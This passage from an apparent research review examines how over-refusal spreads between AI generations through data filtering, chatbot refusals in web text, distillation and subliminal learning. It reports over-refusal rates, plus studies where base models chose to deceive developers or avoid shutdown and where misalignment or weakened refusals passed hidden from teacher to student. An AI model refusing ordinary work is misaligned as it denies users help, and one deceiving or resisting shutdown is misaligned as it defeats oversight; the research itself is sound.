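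All of this concerns models that are not cautious enough. Rathi and Radford ran the most direct test of the opposite problem. They took chat models with 1.8 billion weights, some of which had never read much medical text, and fine-tuned them to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. Then they tried new examples of both. The results depended on how the filter had worked:

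- One filter had replaced individual medical words and phrases with a placeholder. This model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model did, and showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The other had discarded whole documents. This model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

Document filtering, the more common kind, led to severe over-refusal after refusal training that also included many harmless requests with normal answers. The pattern held across three training runs per model, but the models were very small by current standards and the tests covered only one subject.

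Rathi and Radford think refusal training gives a filtered model a fairly easy task, distinguishing words it has learned from words it hasn't. They don't establish why document filtering makes this harder. The reason may be that medical words survive in the pages the filter keeps, while many ordinary words disappear with the pages it drops, so unfamiliar text is no longer a good sign of medical text.

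Their explanation also implies a limit for the better method. When they tested whether the models' internal activations could separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A model that knows little about a field has little basis for distinguishing its topics. If a developer removed virology and then taught the model to refuse dangerous virology questions, it might well refuse the harmless ones too. Nobody in these studies tried that, and it would test over-refusal much better than Alpaca's everyday requests do.

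### When one filter serves several models

A filter connects model generations when developers reuse it, or when an earlier model does the filtering. Developers have long reused filters. C4's word list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions, as Dodge and colleagues point out. C4 was then used to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how OSCAR, another web collection, based its adult-content filter on a list that schools use to control internet access. A rule that makes sense for a classroom may be far too strict for a model that will answer adults' questions about sexual health.

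Models now do much of the filtering work. Llama 3.3 70B drew up O'Brien and colleagues' word list from scientific papers, checked each term, and labelled about 75,000 web documents to help train the classifier. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide which documents were medical. An over-cautious labelling model could cause harmless documents to be filtered out of its successor's training data without adding any refusals to that data. Neither team checked its labelling model for over-caution, but Cui and colleagues' trouble with Claude 3 Opus shows that the risk is real.

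Whether the losses grow depends on how developers build each new dataset. Running the same filter twice on the same documents removes nothing the second time. But if five successive filters each wrongly remove 2 per cent of the remaining harmless text, and their mistakes are unrelated, they remove 9.6 per cent in total. In the earlier example, one filter removed three-quarters of the text on neighbouring subjects. A second filter that was equally strict but made unrelated mistakes would leave about 6 per cent of the original text. In practice, filters trained on similar labels will make many of the same mistakes, so the losses should be smaller.

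The losses also build up only if each developer starts from the last filtered collection instead of the raw web. Some start from filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues applied their filter to DCLM, a collection that another model-based filter had already screened for quality. It is hard to know how common this is among the largest developers. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several had published about filtering for harmful content and found no precise account of what they removed or how much.

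Errors in the labels can also grow. Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a larger one on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the small one at labeling individual tokens, but consistently worse at labeling whole documents. The experiment covered only one such step and used medical text rather than testing for caution, but it suggests that a chain of document filters could become less accurate with each step.

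Larger models may partly offset these losses. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, very aggressive filters lowered performance on harmless subjects at every size, but bigger models made up much of the loss by learning from the remaining text. A much larger successor could therefore perform better than its predecessor on a thinly covered subject, even if its training data were filtered more strictly.

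## AI refusals in pre-training text

Pre-training data includes text written by earlier models, some of it collected from the web and some added on purpose by developers. Because a base model learns to predict its training text, it could learn to refuse from chatbot refusals in that text, before any safety tuning. A direct test would be to train two base models on data that is identical except that only one copy includes chatbot refusals. The existing evidence is less direct and comes from tests of finished base models, estimates of how much web text AI now writes, and experiments with documents about AI behaviour.

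### Base models that refuse

In 2024, many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and compared its replies with those of its chat version. Since a base model only continues text, they presented each request as the user's half of a conversation and let the model write the assistant's half. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

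On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

The 3 per cent figure matters most for over-caution, because inherited over-refusal would show up as refusals of harmless requests, and there were hardly any. Developers want a finished model to refuse harmful requests, so it is not a problem if a base model has inherited that behaviour. But the harmless requests may have been too clearly harmless to reveal over-refusal. Those Kissane and colleagues describe came from Alpaca, and even over-cautious models such as Llama 2 rarely refuse everyday instructions like these.

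Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *SafeEvo*. The base models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused 55 and 61 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another public test set, but only 0.8 and 5.2 per cent (2 and 13) of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Yu and colleagues then gave each model ordinary safety tuning, using either SFT on refusals or DPO on pairs of safe and harmful replies.

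| Model | Training | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Base | 0.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 18.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 5.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 34.8% | 1.0% |

Most of the over-refusal appeared during SFT, which raised the rate by 18 percentage points for Llama and 23 for Qwen. Commercial training should show a smaller increase because it mixes refusals with many helpful replies. The base models' rates were low partly because they had little tendency to refuse this kind of prompt at all, and they gave harmful answers to more than 60 per cent of the unsafe versions.

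Qwen began with more over-refusal than Llama and ended with more under both methods. This is consistent with refusals absorbed in pre-training making a model easier to push into over-refusal. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Yu and colleagues also tested a Mistral model, but they used its instruction-tuned version for these comparisons, so its results don't help here.

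### Whether the refusals came from chatbots

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pre-training data could include its replies. Many of their refusals read like a chatbot's, which is the simplest evidence that they learned to refuse from those replies.

Kissane and colleagues also compared each model's average internal activity on harmful requests with its average activity on harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, the difference they found in the chat version also affected refusals in the base version. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these base models already had.

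That is good evidence about what fine-tuning does, but weaker evidence about where the base model learned to refuse. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so it may well keep the same mechanism whether the base model learned it from ChatGPT outputs or from novels.

The overlap is also less complete than it first appeared. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models from several families, including the same Qwen and Gemma models. The internal pattern linked to refusal differed between the two versions, while the pattern linked to truthfulness hardly changed. The refusal pattern from a tuned model worked in its base model, but the base model's pattern had little effect in the tuned model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the transfer that Kissane and colleagues reported for Qwen and Gemma was from chat model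 to base model.

LLaMA 1 is the main evidence against contamination. Meta collected all of the model's web text before November 2022. The other sources, such as code and books, made up less than a tenth of the data and probably contained no ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. The average for all three base models was 48 per cent, so the two newer ones must also have averaged just under half. In this small sample, exposure to chatbot text may have changed how base models refuse, but there is no sign that it made them refuse more often.

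LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were often short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the base model's refusal pattern, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help, which they call an "incompetent refusal". Some of its ordinary output merely repeated the instruction. A grader that looks for "I'm sorry" can't distinguish refusals caused by confusion from those caused by caution.

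The internal pattern from Vicuna could make LLaMA 1 refuse more, but the two models did not seem to share a single mechanism as the Qwen and Gemma pairs did. Chatbot text in the newer models' training data could explain this difference, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA 1's lower ability or changes in pre-training methods could too. Differences in mechanism are also hard to interpret, because when Yu and colleagues searched one model several times for small groups of components that could produce refusals, the groups shared only 26 per cent of their components on average.

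A comment under the post adds another older model, Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that predates ChatGPT. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers. When the prompt also described an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. Kissane and colleagues used a different prompt layout for each of their models and warn against reading too much into the exact rates. Because a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, anyone comparing base models across generations would have to keep the prompt fixed.

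### Explanations that don't need ChatGPT

Human writing may be enough to teach a base model some refusals. One commenter points out that assistants quite often decline instructions, especially harmful ones. Another expects a base model to predict that a "henchman" would be much less scrupulous than an assistant. On this view, the model refuses because the prompt presents it as a respectable helper. That fits Pythia's jump from 13 to 100 per cent, but many of its replies were too incoherent for this to be strong evidence.

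Other commenters doubted that the newer models were base models in the traditional sense. They offered three explanations, all based on how the developers had prepared the pre-training data:

- Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". With fewer examples of someone complying with a harmful request, a refusal becomes a likelier continuation.
- Alibaba's report on Qwen2 lists instruction data among the pre-training material. If that data includes refusals, the model has in effect had some safety tuning before the official fine-tuning begins.
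- Qwen 1.5 models wrote some of the pre-training data for Qwen2 and filtered some of the rest.

The Qwen details describe the successor to Qwen 1.5, the model that Kissane and colleagues tested. The commenter who raised them was guessing that Alibaba had built Qwen 1.5 in a similar way. The commenter later withdrew the explanation because it could not account for LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering, together with ChatGPT's text, could explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently. Kissane and colleagues accepted that they knew little about the newer models' data and added this to their limitations.

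These explanations have different consequences for later generations. A tendency learned from human writing about assistants doesn't depend on earlier models, so there is no reason for it to grow with each generation. Refusals learned from chatbot replies could become more common as those replies fill more of the web. The Qwen case would be the most direct form of inheritance, because one model generates some of its successor's data, but the developer could inspect and change that data.

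### How much of the web AI writes

The best measurements cover AI text in general rather than refusals. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, the study's detector classed about 35 per cent of newly published sites as AI-written or AI-assisted, up from roughly none before ChatGPT.

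The web crawls that developers collect contain years of older text as well as new pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of all pages that contain text written or edited by AI. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive and a major source of pre-training text. The share was about 24 per cent in August 2026. It has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

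*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in the same archive in July 2026, well below the 24 per cent that Visokay and colleagues found. The figures probably differ because Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors and weighted their sample to match the whole crawl. A large part of the 24 per cent may therefore depend on how well that correction works. Counting only English pages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

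Bestvater and colleagues' figure rises to over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their employer, the Pew Research Center, cautions that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date and that these pages are not a random sample.

Most AI text on the web probably contains no refusals. Someone who asks a chatbot for a product description will publish the description, but has little reason to publish "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The refusals that do appear online probably come from shared conversations, complaints and careless pasting.

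But even a tiny share could add up to a large number. Suppose a developer collects a billion pages, a quarter of them contain AI text, and one in 10,000 of those includes a refusal. The model would be trained on 25,000 refusals. Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA 7B over-cautious with only 2,000 safety examples, but those made up about one in 11 of their fine-tuning examples and came at the end of training. The web refusals would appear on only one page in 40,000, scattered among everything else. The two cases differ too much to infer from the fine-tuning result whether the web refusals would have any effect.

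The closest evidence on chatbot wording comes from *FineWeb* (2024), Hugging Face's account of building a large web dataset. *FineWeb* reports how often seven phrases common in ChatGPT's output appear in successive Common Crawl snapshots. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The phrases include "as a large language model", which often introduces a refusal, and "it's important to note", which often introduces a warning. They also include "delve" and "rich tapestry", so the combined count measures ChatGPT's style more than its caution. The count still suggests that hedging could reach pre-training data more easily than refusal does, because a warning inside a useful answer gets published along with the answer.

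Hugging Face also trained 192 small models, two for each snapshot, and compared their benchmark scores. The newest snapshots did well, so the extra AI text did not seem to cause serious harm. Similar models could be used to test whether base models learn to refuse from refusals in web text. If they do, models trained on recent snapshots should refuse the same prompts more often than models trained on snapshots from before ChatGPT. But Hugging Face's models had only 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on 27 billion tokens, so their replies might be too poor to grade.

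The pages developers keep for training may contain less AI text than the full set they collect. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least linked. In Bestvater and colleagues' 2026 samples, the rates for .edu and .gov pages were only about 1 per cent. A quality filter that prefers established or educational sites would therefore reduce the number of chatbot refusals in the training data, even if it wasn't designed for that purpose.

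### Text about how AI behaves

A model can also learn from descriptions of AI, even if it reads no refusals. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with base models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained a baseline on ordinary data and another model on the same data with most text about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

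The team then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was always misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Change to the training data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
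|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Other models wrote all the synthetic documents, so this is also a case of earlier models' outputs shaping a later base model.

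The effects partly survived further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, then tested them with a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. On the first set of questions, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, much as toxic pre-training text made another model easier to detoxify.

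If caution works in the same way, stories about assistants that refuse too much could make a base model more cautious. People already complain online that chatbots won't answer ordinary questions. Forethought suggests that descriptions of a named system such as Claude could have a stronger effect than those of AI in general, but that later training might weaken the effect considerably. The result for bad examples is another reason for doubt, because the effect of such text could even reverse after tuning.

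These numbers may not apply directly to refusal, because choosing between two listed actions is very different from deciding whether to answer a question about slug poison. The experiment also used a lot of synthetic text, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the first set. Ordinary web text about over-cautious chatbots is surely much rarer. However, removing the natural text about AI also lowered the misaligned share from 45 to 31 per cent, so a large amount of synthetic text isn't always necessary to produce an effect.

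Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of base training. If the same holds for refusals, a small amount of model-written text added late in training could affect a base model as much as a larger amount spread throughout. Developers already add model-written text late in training, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3.

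## Refusals copied through synthetic fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's replies can pass on its caution more directly than training on web text does, because the student learns to copy any refusals among those replies. Nearly all the evidence on this covers a single step from teacher to student, and much of it concerns traits other than over-refusal.

### How a reply becomes a target

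In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) describe the standard method of distillation. The developer shows a teacher model a few example prompts, and the teacher writes similar prompts and answers them. The developer then cleans these pairs and fine-tunes a student model on them. In their experiments, the teacher saw eight examples at a time, and each student trained on 10,000 pairs. For one dataset, they dropped any new prompt that overlapped too much with another. This filter compared only prompts, so it would have kept different questions that all received the same refusal.

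Suppose one of the prompts is the gardener's question about slugs, and the teacher replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with harming animals." Fine-tuning makes this reply more probable. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The formula treats each token of the apology exactly like a token of a good answer. If the teacher refuses a fraction q of questions like this one, and the student refuses a fraction p, the choice between refusing and answering contributes an average loss of

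$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The training loss is lowest when the student refuses exactly as often as its teacher. Real students can refuse more often, because refusals spread to similar prompts during training, or less often, because data cleaning removes some refusals beforehand.

Some data cleaning removes refusals by accident. A developer who keeps only the maths replies with the right final answer will discard refusals along with wrong answers. Open-ended questions have no such check, so the developer has to search for refusals on purpose, and that search can miss hedged replies. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 harmless prompts, refusing 100 and hedging on 200, and a search for phrases like "I cannot" removes 80 of the refusals. Only 20 refusals remain among 920 replies, or about 2 per cent, but the share of hedged replies has risen from 20 to nearly 22 per cent.

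The search also removes the 80 prompts that drew those refusals. These probably include many of the harmless prompts that look harmful and help reduce over-refusal, so it would be better to keep them and get new answers from a less cautious teacher.

### Stock apologies

Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, is an early example of copied phrasing. Its developers trained it in 2023 on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) reports that the refusal phrase "I'm sorry" opened 52 per cent of GPT-3.5's replies, 50 per cent of the smaller Vicuna's and 59 per cent of the larger Vicuna's.

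The match is weak evidence of copying, since people also say sorry when they decline a request. Vicuna's second most common phrase, "As an AI language model", is stronger evidence because it can hardly have come from ordinary human writing. It opened 24 per cent of the smaller model's replies and 21 per cent of the larger one's. The phrase isn't among GPT-3.5's top three, perhaps because ChatGPT used it more in early 2023 and Vicuna kept it after OpenAI had changed ChatGPT. These counts measure how the models word their refusals, and a student model could copy its teacher's wording without refusing the same requests.

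Meta had a similar problem with tone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that phrases such as "I'm sorry" were overused in the fine-tuning data, so Meta adjusted the proportion of examples that contained them. Deleting all of those examples would have removed many correct refusals.

Developers sometimes copy refusals deliberately. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* proposes Claude as a teacher because it refused more concisely and was harder to trick into harmful replies. The method keeps only prompts for which both the teacher's and the student's replies were rated safe. An unnecessary refusal would presumably pass this check, because refusing a harmless request harms nobody.

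### Students compared with their teachers

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the teacher consistently refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The teacher was an ordinary chat model with an added steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations, here towards refusal. The student started as the same model without the vector. It wrote its own replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training moved its probabilities for 50 refusal-related tokens towards the teacher's.

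A student based on Qwen2.5-7B did not copy its teacher's refusals wholesale. Across seven safety tests, it gave harmful replies 1.48 per cent of the time on average, down from 4.59 per cent before training. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, its replies beat an older model's 93.98 per cent of the time, compared with 95.96 per cent before training. A model that refused everything would have lost nearly all of those comparisons, though ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal.

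The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. The student learned from the teacher only on harmful requests, where refusing was right, so the teacher's refusals of harmless requests never became training targets. Ordinary distillation is more likely to pass on such refusals, because most of its prompts are harmless and nearly every refusal in the data is a mistake.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, refused 32 per cent of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.52 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The comparison leaves out the teacher model, so it can't show whether the distilled models copied the refusals or developed them during training. The distilled models declined only 8.15 per cent of questions about events after their training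 data ended, where declining is often sensible, so they had not become more cautious about everything.

The choice of teacher seems to matter for safety in general. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students were trained on the outputs of several reasoning models, their safety varied with the teacher. Larger and more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. The tests measured replies to harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how a teacher's excess caution carries over.

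Distillation can also make a student model less cautious. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became better at harmless tasks but complied with harmful requests more often. The helpful answers in distillation data probably outweigh the student's earlier safety training, so even a mildly over-cautious teacher could produce a less cautious student if its refusals were rare enough in the data.

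### One teacher or several

Mixing replies from several models can dilute one model's over-caution without removing it. If one teacher refuses 12 per cent of a set of harmless prompts and three others refuse 2 per cent each, an equal mix of their replies contains 4.5 per cent refusals. A student that copied this mix would refuse less often than the most cautious teacher but more often than the other three.

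Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how the number of source models affects a student, though they measured diversity and safety rather than over-refusal. They used about 15,000 prompts that already had human answers. For the single-source data, a Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt. For the multi-source data, four models of roughly similar size, including Llama, split the prompts among them. The students were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies of both on the human answers.

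The models' replies were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in vocabulary. Schaffelder and Gatt tested how this affected the students by measuring how predictable their replies were to the original, untuned Llama, using perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. The original 8B model's own replies scored 1.30. The student's replies scored 1.26 after single-source training, 1.38 after multi-source training, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Training on one source slightly narrowed the student's writing, while training on several slightly broadened it. Students trained on several sources were also better at predicting human text.

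If the same holds for refusals, a student with one teacher should rely more on that teacher's stock phrases. But the single teacher was always a Llama model, from the same family as the student, so some of the narrowing may come from training on familiar text rather than from having only one teacher. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of diversity from the effects of other differences between their datasets.

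Training on more sources did not consistently make the students safer. When the harmful prompts included jailbreaks (instructions meant to trick a model into complying), 39.4 per cent of all replies from the 8B models were both harmful and well written. The single-source student, one of four versions tested, produced 36.3 per cent of those replies. With single-source training, the 70B model became safer as the source model grew from small to medium, but with multi-source training it became more dangerous as the source models grew.

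Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models with different refusal rules may give a student model conflicting signals. This is plausible, and it could affect harmless requests too. A student trained on one teacher's answer to a question about household poisons and another's refusal of a very similar question might learn to refuse based on a superficial difference in wording. Their tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether this happens.

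### Traits that pass without visible traces

In the examples so far, a developer could find the copied behaviour by reading the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers used a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the teacher that it loved owls. They then had the teacher continue sequences of numbers and removed any output that referred to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

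Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. A misaligned teacher could also pass on misaligned behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out those with negative associations. When teacher and student start from different models, however, the student usually learns to write similar numbers without acquiring the trait.

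Fine-tuning data for a chatbot consists mostly of prose, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through paraphrases. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to paraphrase them faithfully. One version of the teacher had a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, and a neutral version had no system prompt. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The team discarded refusals, paraphrases that scored 0.95 or below, and paraphrases that contained words related to the animal. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher.

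Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls could have been due to chance.

The result held even when the sentences contradicted the trait. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A third model rechecked the accepted paraphrases and rejected only 1 to 2 per cent, so softened insults probably don't explain the effect.

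This suggests that even if a developer deleted every refusal and warning from a cautious teacher's replies, some of the caution might still reach a student that started from the same model. But animal preferences are very different from over-refusal, and preferences for three of the five animals Gisler and colleagues tested transferred weakly or not at all.

### The dispute over the cause

Several papers from 2026 try to explain why numbers about nothing should change a model's favourite animal, and they differ on how much the effect should worry developers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector. They estimated it by averaging the difference that the prompt made to the teacher's activations h across many inputs x:

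$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

A vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student model trained on those numbers starts with the same weights, so it most easily reproduces them by acquiring a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Different models represent cats differently, so the trait rarely transfers between them.

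Blank and colleagues supported this account with two interventions. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the matching shift in a trained student, over half of its new preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector to Qwen2.5-7B had no effect on its preferences, and its students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. But the vector doesn't explain the whole effect, since adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats.

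Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) take a more dismissive view, as the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. In the experiments, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. For Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained.

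The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student to continue number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student's answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf" 97.9 per cent of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9 per cent of the time under Qwen's usual prompt. Caution passed on this way would be unreliable if the system prompt changed, although developers often use the same one in training and deployment.

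Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in any of three models when they trained all the weights. Small teams use LoRA because it needs less hardware, but a large developer can update every weight, and would then be less exposed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used. It's unclear whether that service uses LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.

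Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason not to dismiss the effect as an artefact. Suppose a teacher writes data under a system prompt s*, and a researcher tries to predict that data with the same model under some other prompt s. The average loss is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

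The last term measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Under mild assumptions, it is zero only when s is the teacher's own prompt. So in principle, the numbers contain enough information to identify the instruction to love cats.

Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for prompts with a low loss. It produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B. It also worked on sequences from Llama 3 models whose students hardly changed, so the trait was in the data even though the students had not learned it.

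Two changes to training each strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in the Llama 3 models. One added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and the other restricted training to the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers for the model to process. The embedding result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effect occurs only with LoRA.

These papers suggest that subliminal learning happens, but not reliably. A teacher's outputs can contain traces of its traits, and the details of training determine whether a student acquires them. Full fine-tuning may protect students at present, but a developer who changes the training method couldn't count on that protection. Mixing in other data helps. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of the dataset with unrelated numbers, the student's preference weakened as the share of biased data fell.

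Developers may also be able to look for hidden traits directly. The search by Hu and colleagues works on a dataset before anyone trains a student on it, and might turn up a prompt such as "be extremely careful" if a cautious teacher wrote the data. But it was much less reliable when the bias came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a check that compares the model's activations before and after training.

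The other big limit is the need for a shared starting model. A company that pre-trains a new base model for each release doesn't meet this condition, so a hidden trait would have trouble passing between releases. It could pass more easily within a release, when an early version of a model writes fine-tuning data for a later version built on the same base. Hu and colleagues also note exceptions to the condition, in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, as a chatbot's fine-tuning data does. But according to Gisler and colleagues, text in those experiments still had some detectable association with the trait after filtering.

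### Refusal as the hidden trait

None of these experiments used over-refusal as the trait. The closest is in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, where König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals rather than strengthening them. Earlier research showed that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. By Blank and colleagues' account, this makes refusal a good candidate for subliminal learning, because a steering vector can represent it well.

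König and colleagues weakened that direction by different amounts in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each resulting model (the teacher) answered the same harmless prompts, taken from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the same model (the student) was trained on its answers. The table shows how often teachers and students gave unsafe replies to 100 harmful prompts.

| Weakening of the teacher's refusals | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
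|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The students became less likely to refuse harmful requests, though they had trained only on answers to harmless ones. König and colleagues measured how much passed on by dividing the student's change by the teacher's. Unsafe replies rose by 88 percentage points in the most altered Qwen teacher and 54 in its student, a ratio of 0.61. For Llama 2 the ratio was 0.32, and a moderately altered teacher had almost no effect. If the ratio stayed below one each time a student became the next teacher, the trait would fade, but König and colleagues tested only one round.

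The transfer may not have been entirely hidden. The team discarded repetitive and failed replies but describes no filter for apologies, warnings or tone. Llama 2 is prone to over-refusal, so its unaltered version may have hedged on or declined some of the harmless prompts that the altered version answered. The students could then have learned from this visible difference.

Steering a teacher in a random direction might also produce odd text that damages a student's safety training. König and colleagues recommend testing this. The students of the unaltered teachers hardly changed, so ordinary fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. All the students were also trained with a version of LoRA, the method with which subliminal learning appears most readily.

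Stronger refusals may not pass from teacher to student as easily as weaker ones. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks can erode refusals, so a student may need little influence from its teacher to refuse less. A test of over-caution would strengthen the teacher's refusals, remove every refusal and warning from its answers to harmless prompts, and train students on those answers, some with LoRA and others by updating all their weights. If those students refused more of XSTest's safe prompts than students of an unaltered teacher, cleaning the data would not be enough to stop over-caution from passing on.

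## Rewards, AI judges and models that decline to produce data

Reinforcement learning can make a model more cautious without giving it example refusals to imitate, because the model learns from the scores its own replies receive. An earlier model often gives those scores, so its preferences can shape its successor. Declining to write training data can have a similar influence. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from tests of AI judges outside training or from studies of traits other than caution.

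### How a reward comes to favour caution

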